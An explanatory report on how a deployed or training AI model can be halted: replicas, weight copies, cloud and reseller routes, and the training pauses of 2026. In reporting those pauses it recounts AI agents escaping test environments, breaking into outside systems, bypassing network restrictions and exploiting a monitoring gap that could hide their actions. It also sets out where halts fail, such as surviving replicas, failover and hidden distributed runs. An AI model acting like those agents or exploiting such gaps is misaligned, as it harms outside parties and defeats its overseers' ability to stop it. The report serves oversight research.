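# Halting a deployed AI model across clouds, resellers and GPU providers

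## What does it mean to serve a model, and to stop serving it?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To use it, somebody has to load it into the memory of suitable computers, which then calculate with the numbers to turn a question into an answer. Engineers call this inference, or serving the model, to distinguish it from training, which produced the numbers. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a German-language news report on the release of one such file, anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own servers and does not need the maker's cloud. They do need enough hardware, which for the largest models means one or more specialised servers.

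Training a model is roughly one coordinated job under one developer, but serving it can involve many machines with different owners, so switching off a dangerous model may mean stopping it in many places. Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, says in its guide *Multi-Cloud Capacity Management* that a high-volume service with users worldwide needs thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) in many places. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the developer who trains a model is often a different party from the deployer who serves it, and that the user is a third. Yet every compute threshold in Ansari's survey of AI rules, including the EU's, is based on the computation used for training, and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation used to run the trained model.

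### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Singapore asks Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to find a bug. Software on her laptop sends her question, the earlier conversation and a key that identifies her account to an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for a model. Software at the endpoint checks that the key is valid, that she is within her usage limits, and that she is allowed to use the model she named. If any check fails, she gets an error message and her request never reaches the model.

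An endpoint is an address that programs look up to find a service, much like an entry in a phone book. In October 2025, automation at Amazon's cloud division accidentally deleted the plan behind the endpoint of a database service in Northern Virginia, one of its regions (a region is a cloud provider's named group of data centers in one area). According to Amazon's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, all the numerical addresses behind the endpoint vanished at once, in a disruption that lasted 14.5 hours. Customers' programs could no longer find the service, even though its servers were still there.

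Once the account check passes, a router, also called a load balancer, chooses where to send the request. Baseten recommends a global load balancer that weighs distance against spare capacity, and estimates roughly five milliseconds of delay for each time zone a request crosses. Our programmer's request would ideally go to a cluster in or near Singapore, unless the machines there were full. Within the cluster, another load balancer passes the request to a replica, which is one complete running copy of the model. The replica processes the whole message and generates its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), which travel back to the laptop.

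Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a service that reaches users through the company's own platform and two outside clouds, and runs on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. From 5 August 2025, the routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. On Amazon's cloud it peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Customers who requested the same model were in effect using three separate fleets of servers, each with its own faults.

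The repair also reached those fleets at different times, even though the developer made a single decision and everyone cooperated. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September and finished the rollout by 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and by 18 September on Amazon's. Two weeks is a poor estimate of how long an emergency halt would take, because refusing requests needs much less testing than new routing code, which has to be tested on every platform.

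### The size of one copy

How many machines does a replica need? Mistral AI, a Paris company, offers a convenient case because it publishes its weights. It opened a preview of its largest model on 6 October 2026 and released the weights for download on 29 October. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the size as 1.05 trillion parameters, a parameter being one of the numbers in the file. At one byte per parameter the sum is short:

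1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes (TB)

A common AI server, NVIDIA's DGX B200, contains eight accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) with 1,440 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a data sheet for the board with the same eight chips, lists 180 GB per chip, which gives the same total. The weights therefore fit in one server, with about 390 GB left over. This is consistent with Mistral's documentation, in which every example uses eight GPUs, according to news.at.

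Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts" model. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step of calculation uses four of them plus one that is always on, so only about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the amount of calculation but saves hardly any memory, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and a server that has to answer quickly keeps all of them loaded.

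Most of the spare 0.39 TB goes to the key-value (KV) cache, where a replica stores intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. The cache grows with the length of the conversations and the number of users. Temporary results and the serving software also take up some of the space. vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a set of instructions for a popular serving program, notes that a single B200 chip holds that smaller model's weights (about 134 GB) but leaves little room for the cache. It recommends eight chips of an older type, the H200, with four B200s as an alternative. For another model, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* suggests reducing the maximum length of a conversation to save memory.

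The memory a model needs depends as much on the number of bytes per parameter as on the number of parameters. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would need 2.1 TB and would not fit on the server. NVIDIA compressed its 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, from 1,121 GB at 16 bits per parameter to 352.3 GB, mostly by storing the experts at 4 bits, and reports that this halved the hardware the model needs.

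Some models are too big for one server. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, two of these servers would hold it with only 0.08 TB to spare, so an operator would want a third server or a compressed version. Anthropic says it splits its models across tens of chips or more. Operators also sometimes use one set of machines to read the prompt and another to write the answer, as NVIDIA describes for Mistral Large 3. A replica is thus one server or a small group of servers, and its chips depend on one another, so if one fails, the replica usually stops.

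Replicas do not depend on each other in this way. A replica in Frankfurt holds all the weights and answers just as well if every replica in Virginia shuts down. An operator who stops 99 of 100 replicas makes the service slow and overloaded, but the last one can still do everything the model could do before. Taking the model out of use entirely requires stopping every replica.

### Why a training run stops more easily

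Training uses a similar number of chips to update a single set of weights. Each group of accelerators processes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results so that they all start the next step with the same weights. A large run repeats this process for weeks. If an essential part becomes unavailable, the rest can't continue correctly and the job stops. Engineers or their software must then reconfigure the job to run without that part or restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from an earlier step.

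Hardware in a large GPU cluster can fail several times a day. Baseten cites Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, whose training run on 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is nearly eight a day, or about one per 50,000 hours of GPU time. If the same 16,000 GPUs were serving a model that fits on eight, and failed at the same rate, there would still be about eight failures a day, but each would take down only one of 2,000 replicas. The router would send that replica's traffic to the others, and hardly anyone would notice.

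These interruptions were accidents, and Meta's engineers wanted the run to continue. They show how closely the parts of a training run depend on one another, but not whether anyone could make a determined developer stop. Checkpoints also limit what a halt achieves. Each one is a complete set of weights, so a developer who cancels a run halfway still has a usable, if less capable, model and can later resume training from the same point.

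### Five ways to halt a model

"Halting" a deployed model can mean any of five actions, and the right one depends on the concern. If a model gives dangerous answers to the public, refusing requests may be enough. If agents are already doing damage, somebody has to end their sessions. If the fear is that a thief or a hostile government will run the model, only what happens to the weights matters much.

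An operator can refuse new requests by changing the account check so that every request for the model returns an error. This is usually called access revocation. It is quick, easy to reverse, and harms no other service on the same machines. However, the replicas stay loaded and the weights stay on the disks, so staff with internal access, or customers of another endpoint that has not changed its check, can still use the model. The refusal also applies only to that operator's service. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) marks that model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs new projects to its successor. Even if Mistral refused all requests for the old model, others could still run the published weights on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips by following the instructions in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*.

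**Ending running sessions and agents.** A session is a series of exchanges with a model. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop and acts on the answers, for instance by running commands or editing files. The program often runs on the customer's computer or on a rented machine elsewhere, and it needs the model only for the next answer. If the operator checks every request, it can refuse the agent's next call. If it checks only when a session opens, an agent that has already started may keep working for hours. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the server that had taken the first one, so a halt that only redirected new conversations could miss those already under way.

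The effects of what agents have already done remain after their sessions end. A script that an agent scheduled for tonight will still run, even though the model has stopped. If an agent was halfway through moving a database, the database stays half moved. This is a real drawback of abrupt halts and a reason an operator might prefer to let harmless sessions finish. Some agent programs also switch to another model when the first returns an error, and that model then continues the work.

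To stop the replicas, the operator unloads the model from the accelerators, which also clears the KV caches. The operator has to do this by setting the intended number of copies to zero. Serving systems are built to survive the loss of individual copies, so if someone kills them one at a time, the software may well treat them as broken and start new ones. In the design that Baseten recommends, a control plane (the software that decides which models run where) monitors all the clusters and repairs gaps, and traffic moves to another cluster when one fails. Disconnecting the control plane would not stop the replicas either, because each cluster can go on serving without it.

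After a proper stop, the accelerators are free for other work and the weight files remain on local disks or in the cloud provider's storage. Restarting the model can be fast. At 10 GB per second, a server reads 1.05 TB in under two minutes.

**Deleting the weights** is the only one of the five actions that takes away a host's ability to restart the model on its own. It is also the hardest to complete. A host may keep the file in central storage in each region, on individual servers' disks and in backups, perhaps along with compressed or customised versions, and one surviving file is enough to restart the model. An outsider trying to confirm the deletion has to rely mostly on the host's word. Even a complete deletion at one company doesn't affect copies held by other weight holders, meaning organisations that can run the model from their own file without the developer's continuing consent.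 The developer would normally keep a copy too, so the model could return.

**Cutting power to the machines.** A power cut works even if the software fails to respond to commands or its operators refuse to cooperate. Accelerator memory loses its contents without electricity, so every replica on those machines stops within moments, along with any unrelated services they host. Replicas at other sites take over the traffic, as in any other outage. The disks keep their contents, so when power returns, the servers start up and, unless someone has changed their configuration, load the model and begin answering requests again.

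## How concentrated is training, and how have training runs been stopped?

Few data centers have enough chips and electricity for the largest training runs, and most of those that outsiders have identified are in the United States. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks them by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. In November 2026 the three largest were New Carlisle, an Anthropic and Amazon site, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW); Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 MW; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

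Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. If it knows which chips a site has, it multiplies their number by the power that each chip's server draws. Otherwise it often relies on the size of the cooling equipment. It reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW, and the order of the top two is uncertain. Colossus 2 may still lead in computing capacity. Epoch AI's database *AI data centers* describes it as the world's largest in a note dated the same day as the ranking. The database lists Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

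Six developers appear in Epoch AI's lists of the largest current, planned and former record-holding sites: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. This is a rough count of the organisations that can train at this scale, because it misses developers that rent space in smaller data centers and mixes owners with users. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, and Epoch AI's notes on Colossus 2 cite a source on Anthropic's use of that site from June 2026. A frontier developer may therefore train on a competitor's machines, in which case a second party, the site's owner, could also stop a run by cutting the power.

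### How much of a site is training?

The size of a data center is a poor guide to how much training happens there. Epoch AI counts any facility with specialised AI hardware, whether companies use it to experiment on models, train them or serve them, and warns that one data center may run many jobs at once or have several users.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, gives a rough sense of the proportions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described it as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, presumably Abilene. Suppose each GPU, with its share of the server around it, needs two kilowatts:

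100,000 GPUs × 2 kilowatts = 200 MW

That is about a quarter of the 824 MW at Abilene. The estimate is crude, because OpenAI gave only a lower bound for the number of GPUs and the site may have been smaller during the run. Still, even a record run probably leaves capacity at the same site for other work.

To know how much of a developer's computing a training halt would leave untouched, we need a reliable figure for how its chips are divided between training, research and serving. Epoch's ranking doesn't provide one, since it measures capacity regardless of how it is used. Serving appears to take a large and growing share. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of computing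 power could immediately use chips freed by a training pause to serve more customers.

### One run, several places

Companies can also spread a single run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community of contributors pools its chips without a central coordinator. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a run.

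Developers already train frontier models across multiple data centers. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither has published how far apart the sites are. Each site does part of the work on its own copy of the model, as groups of chips do within one data center. This used to require extremely fast connections between sites, but newer algorithms let the copies train for longer before exchanging updates, often cutting communication by as much as a factor of 500.

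Electricity gives companies a strong reason to go further in this direction. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5,000 MW or more by 2030. The biggest site on Epoch's list, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is planned to reach less than half of that (about 2,263 MW in 2028). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that, if trends hold, the largest run two years on could use computing power equal to 2.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of about 1.8 million when finished.

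A distributed run is harder to stop from outside. If someone cuts the power at one site, the others may be able to carry on with their own copies of the model, especially if the sites exchange results only occasionally. The developer can still stop the run about as easily, because the same engineers control all the sites and can cancel the whole job. Frontier training has become more geographically spread out, but control over it is no less concentrated.

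Decentralised training could also change how training is controlled, but in mid-2025 it was far from the frontier. Kryś and colleagues report that two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Mistral Large 4 has about a hundred times as many parameters. Later decentralised runs may well be larger, because the field was moving quickly and its startups had raised around $145 million.

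In INTELLECT-1, one of these runs, the participants synchronised their copies only once every 38 minutes. In a fully decentralised network, members would coordinate directly with one another, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and replace any GPU that dropped out. Nobody could halt such a run by switching off a server or giving an order to a company. Kryś and colleagues note that no project had built such a network. Most still depended on a central server to combine the results or an organisation to assign the work, and it is possible to intervene at either point.

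There are also reasons to doubt that decentralised runs will catch up. The models they produced performed worse than others of similar size. INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect made by training an existing model further in this way, seemed to do worse than the original, though the method may not have been the cause. A decentralised run could conceivably pool enough hardware, since the volunteer science project Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. But AI training is a different kind of workload, and large companies can apply any improvement in the algorithms to far more chips. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay ahead.

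A more immediate problem is that the same algorithms make it easier to hide a training run by splitting it across several cloud providers. Each provider would see only a modest job and have no reason to report it. The providers would have to share information to detect the full run, and nobody will order it stopped until it is detected.

### Training that looks like serving

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes training harder to distinguish from serving. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, inside a simulated workspace called an environment. Software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Replicas of the model produce the attempts through inference, generating tokens, calling tools and running code much as they would for a paying customer. The training process periodically gives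 them new weights.

An RL run therefore contains something like a private serving fleet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes safeguards that treat it as one. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates during RL, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI says the safeguards use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor.

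If engineers stop only the process that updates the weights, the model stops learning, but agents already working on tasks may continue. To end the run properly, engineers also have to stop the model's replicas and the agents' environments. One company controls all of these, which makes them much easier to stop than a model deployed on several clouds, but it still has to find them. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, its teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they found and stopped one more checkpoint from that family on 29 July.

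### The pauses of July and August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their own training in the summer of 2026. These pauses are evidence of how a developer stops when it chooses to, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could force a developer to stop.

OpenAI's pause began with that July incident, in which agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused inference by its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others had to wait for changes.

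OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It announced this on 18 August but did not say when the pause began or ended, or how long the jobs took to stop. By then it had a second reason for caution, because on 7 August it had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that the government did not make the decision.

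Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, along with other research and work on customer products. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

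OpenAI's largest planned RL run waited longer. *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August, after the company had introduced new security requirements, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI's two accounts leave it unclear how far the run had got before the pause. In August the company called it "planned", but in September it wrote of having "restarted" it. This affects how strong the case is as evidence, because delaying a run that has not started is much easier than interrupting one in progress.

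Anthropic's pauses followed incidents in its own cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a setup mistake in an outside testing environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

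After Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests of those models. It also stopped using higher-risk RL environments on them for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The training pause applied to particular environments, though Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described it more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models. An RL run can draw on many environments, so a developer can remove the worrying ones and train on the rest. Most of Anthropic's RL had resumed by the time it announced the pauses on 31 August. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that some high-risk environments remained off until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools.

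Neither company had promised to stop for any fixed length of time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that the point was for laboratories to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, cautioned that nothing guaranteed they would, partly because of market pressure. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult to reach. Any proposal for a global pause on training would face the same obstacle on a larger scale.

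### The September pause

OpenAI's next halt offers the best evidence on timing. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

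A month earlier, OpenAI had set out a much faster procedure for its most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The delay in September was five times as long, though it is unclear whether that alert fell into the most serious category. It involved a single run on systems that OpenAI controlled, two months after an incident that had put the whole company on guard. The cause appears to have been a failed automatic stop and human uncertainty, and involving more organisations would not make either problem easier to deal with.

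OpenAI then widened the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference. The halted inference seems to have been OpenAI's own, because when the company later announced that work had resumed, it referred to RL training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If so, customers could keep using the released models while OpenAI stopped its own staff from using comparable ones with tools.

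The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, which dates its start to the incident. Most of the work probably stopped for somewhat less time, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. It decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

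The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a halt depends on an alert and monitoring misses the behaviour that should trigger the alert, staff may not know that they need to consider a halt.

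OpenAI has since begun to treat pauses as a normal part of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, lists pausing internal training among the ways the company sets its pace, along with holding back finished models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Within OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

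## How does a closed-weight frontier model reach its users?

When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, it only had to stop work that its own staff controlled. Once a model is released, other companies are often involved in providing it. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning the developer does not publish the weights, but customers can often use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as through the developer. In some cases the cloud company runs the model itself.

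Anthropic's Claude is a useful example because Anthropic publishes separate documentation for each cloud. Its current flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, launched on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same day, but only to vetted organisations. Mythos uses the same underlying model without Fable's blocks on high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests, so anyone who halted Fable 5.2 because of the underlying model's capabilities would have to halt Mythos 5.2 as well.

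### The routes to Claude

The simplest route is Anthropic's own chat app or its API, which lets other programs send requests. Anthropic holds the customer's account, checks each request and operates the servers, although other companies own some of them.

AWS offers Claude in two ways, and announced both for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the day the model launched (AWS, 2026). One is Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from many developers. AWS operates the endpoint and the servers, sets usage limits and decides which customers may use each model. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

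The other is Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) launched on 11 May. Customers sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks the customer's credentials, creates a signed token confirming them, and forwards it to Anthropic. Either company can therefore refuse a request. Despite the name, Anthropic may still process requests outside AWS if the customer set up its workspace before 18 September 2026.

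Splitting the work this way could delay stopping an agent. On Claude Platform on AWS, an agent that Anthropic hosts can work for up to six hours without a message from the user before it needs fresh authentication. If AWS alone blocked the account, an agent already running might continue until then. Anthropic runs the model, so it could presumably stop the agent sooner.

Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for businesses. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, both operated by Anthropic. Some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's Azure machines, but the Fable models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. A company that buys Fable 5.2 through Microsoft gets an Azure account, address and bill for a model that Anthropic serves. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic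 is also the seller.

Google Cloud has two Claude services, one run by Google and the other by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains that Google sets the quotas, bills customers and decides when to retire each model on the service it runs. Google could therefore retire a model on a different day than Anthropic does.

Many people use Claude without an account at any of these companies. GitHub Copilot, for example, is a coding assistant that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. In July 2026, GitHub listed AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud as the hosts of its Claude models. Its GPT models ran at OpenAI and in GitHub's own part of Azure, and its Gemini models ran on Google Cloud. Programmers pick a model by name and don't need to know which company is running it. For business customers, GitHub leaves Claude Fable 5.1 off until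 the customer's administrator turns it on.

A reseller such as OpenRouter passes each request to another company's endpoint and returns the answer, so it never needs the weights. AI API Radar's *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial comparison of providers, lists OpenRouter among five platforms that offered Fable 5 on launch day. Zuplo makes gateway software that forwards requests to Bedrock, and if Bedrock returns an error because a model doesn't support a certain kind of request, the gateway passes that error on to the customer. A reseller's customers might see something similar during a halt. The reseller can no longer offer a model if all its suppliers refuse it, but if only one refuses, it may be able to send the same request to another.

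The table below compares the routes. The companies' documentation does not list who may switch a model off, so the last column is partly inferred from who runs each check.

| Route | Who owns the machines | Who operates the endpoint | Where the weights are | Who holds the customer's account | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps and API | Anthropic and its suppliers | Anthropic | Servers that Anthropic operates | Anthropic | Anthropic |
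| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS, possibly others for older workspaces | Anthropic, behind an AWS sign-in | Servers that Anthropic operates | AWS and Anthropic | Either company |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS accounts that Anthropic cannot enter | AWS | AWS, on its own decision or at Anthropic's request |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google's cloud | Google | Google, on its own decision or at Anthropic's request |
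| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic, behind an Azure address | Azure servers that Anthropic operates | Microsoft | Anthropic for the model, Microsoft for the account |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic (includes Fable) | Anthropic and its suppliers | Anthropic, behind an Azure address | Servers that Anthropic operates | Microsoft | Anthropic for the model, Microsoft for the account |
| GitHub Copilot (Claude models) | AWS, Anthropic's suppliers or Google | GitHub, in front of the three hosts | With the hosts | GitHub | GitHub, or each host for its own share |
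| OpenRouter and other resellers | Whichever host the reseller uses | The reseller, in front of that host | With the host | The reseller | The reseller or the host |

Halting a model on one route may only move its traffic to another. Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock have separate pools of capacity, and Anthropic notes that customers can use several platforms and switch between them when one fails. A customer that has set this up could switch to Anthropic's API within seconds of losing Fable 5 on Bedrock. Likewise, if Anthropic switched off only its own servers, the customer could continue using the model through Bedrock.

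### Who can get at the weights?

Customers on all these routes send and receive text but never get the weights file. The cloud company, however, may have to store a copy.

Bedrock has the most detailed public description. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where the service operates. After a developer delivers its model to AWS, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in those accounts. AWS does not mention the weights separately, but a model can't run without them. Poolside, another developer whose models run on Bedrock, says the weights are stored encrypted in such an account. Developers cannot access the accounts, so they cannot see customers' prompts, and Anthropic cannot log in and delete its own model.

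According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS built Mantle, Bedrock's current serving engine, so that its operators would have no technical means of reaching customer data. The design probably also makes it harder for AWS staff to copy the model's weights, because a server holds the weights in the same memory as the prompts, and staff who can't get into the server can't easily read either. This is an inference from the design, since AWS's promise concerns customer data. AWS could still switch the servers off without looking inside them.

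There appears to be no public information on who holds the keys that decrypt Claude's weights. Neither AWS's description of the deployment accounts nor Anthropic's guides to Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry cover it. Some of these services let customers supply their own encryption keys, but those keys protect the customer's stored content, not the model.

In a dispute, whether Anthropic could halt Claude on AWS without AWS's cooperation would depend on who holds the keys needed to load the model. If a server had to get a key from Anthropic every time it loaded Claude, Anthropic could refuse, and AWS would be unable to start new replicas. Existing replicas would keep running until somebody restarted them, so the halt would be slow. If AWS holds the keys, Anthropic has to ask AWS to stop and rely on its contract if AWS refuses.

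An older arrangement let a customer run a closed model on machines it managed itself. The workplace messaging company Slack began its AI service in 2023 on SageMaker, an AWS service for running models. It used what it calls an "escrow" virtual private cloud, a walled-off part of AWS's network that kept Slack from accessing the developer's weights and the developer from accessing Slack's data. Slack still did much of the operator's work, including placing the model's containers (sealed packages of software) in several regions, balancing traffic between them and adding or removing capacity as demand changed.

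The arrangement shows that a customer can decide when and where copies of a file run without being able to see the file. In its account, Slack doesn't say whether the developer could have stopped the containers remotely. Slack is also describing its own security to its customers, without details that an outsider could check. Slack began moving to Bedrock in mid-2024, partly because GPUs were scarce and partly because new Claude models often reached Bedrock weeks or months before they reached SageMaker.

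### One name, many regions

A customer who asks Bedrock for Claude Fable 5 does not choose a server, and often doesn't choose a region either. The customer chooses an inference profile, which is a rule about where AWS may process the request. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's official information page, distinguishes three options:

- In-region processing keeps a request in the one region the customer names.
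- A geographic profile lets AWS send it to any of several regions in a broad area, such as the United States.
- The global profile lets AWS send it anywhere in the world.

The prefix on the model's name selects the profile, so a request for "us.anthropic.claude-fable-5" follows the geographic rule and one for "global.anthropic.claude-fable-5" follows the global rule. The programmer in Singapore could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only through the global profile, so a server in Ohio might answer a question she sent to a Singapore address.

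Customers can call Fable 5 through the global profile from 33 regions and through the US profile from six, four in the United States and two in Canada. Bedrock also has a newer endpoint, where AWS lists Fable 5 only for in-region use in Northern Virginia.

The 33 regions in this list are where a request can start. The replica that answers may be on another continent, so the list does not show that AWS keeps the weights in 33 places. For the US profile, AWS also lists where requests can end up, which is better evidence of where the replicas are. A request from Northern Virginia may go to Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. Requests from Northern California and the two Canadian regions may go to those same three or stay where they began. That makes six possible destinations, so Fable 5 should have replicas in at least six AWS regions. The real number could be much higher, since AWS does not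 give the destinations for the global profile on that page.

Anthropic's and AWS's documents do not quite match. Anthropic lists 27 regions for the whole Claude range on Bedrock's newer endpoint, seven of which allow a request to stay in a single region. It also names Fable 5 among the models with global routing there, while AWS marks global routing as unsupported. One of the pages may be out of date. An outsider trying to confirm that a model had stopped everywhere would have trouble listing the places to check.

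Google's version works similarly. Its global endpoint sends a request to any region with spare capacity, and its multi-region endpoints keep the request within the United States or the European Union. Single-region endpoints exist only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older models, so customers who want newer Claude models have to let Google choose the region.

A deployment's name can also hide which model it runs. In Foundry, a customer can give its Claude deployment any name, and its programs use that name instead of the official one. Someone searching a company's software for "claude-fable-5" could therefore miss the deployment. The developer or host should still be able to stop the model, because the custom name must be matched to the official one before a replica can answer.

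### Why developers accept the spread

The most obvious reason is capacity. Google Cloud gives this as the purpose of its global endpoint for Claude. GitHub (2025) promised Copilot users higher limits and better service when it added Google Cloud and Anthropic as hosts for two Claude Sonnet models.

Using several hosts also protects customers against outages. By early 2026, Slack had added Google Cloud so that an outage across all of AWS would not take down its AI features. Its software now monitors each endpoint for errors and slow answers, and automatically moves traffic to another model when an endpoint performs too badly. It then sends that endpoint a small number of requests and gradually restores traffic as it recovers. During a halt, software like this would make the loss of a model much less disruptive for users, as long as the substitute was not halted too. It would also keep sending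 requests to the halted model, and could resume using it without anyone at Slack deciding to.

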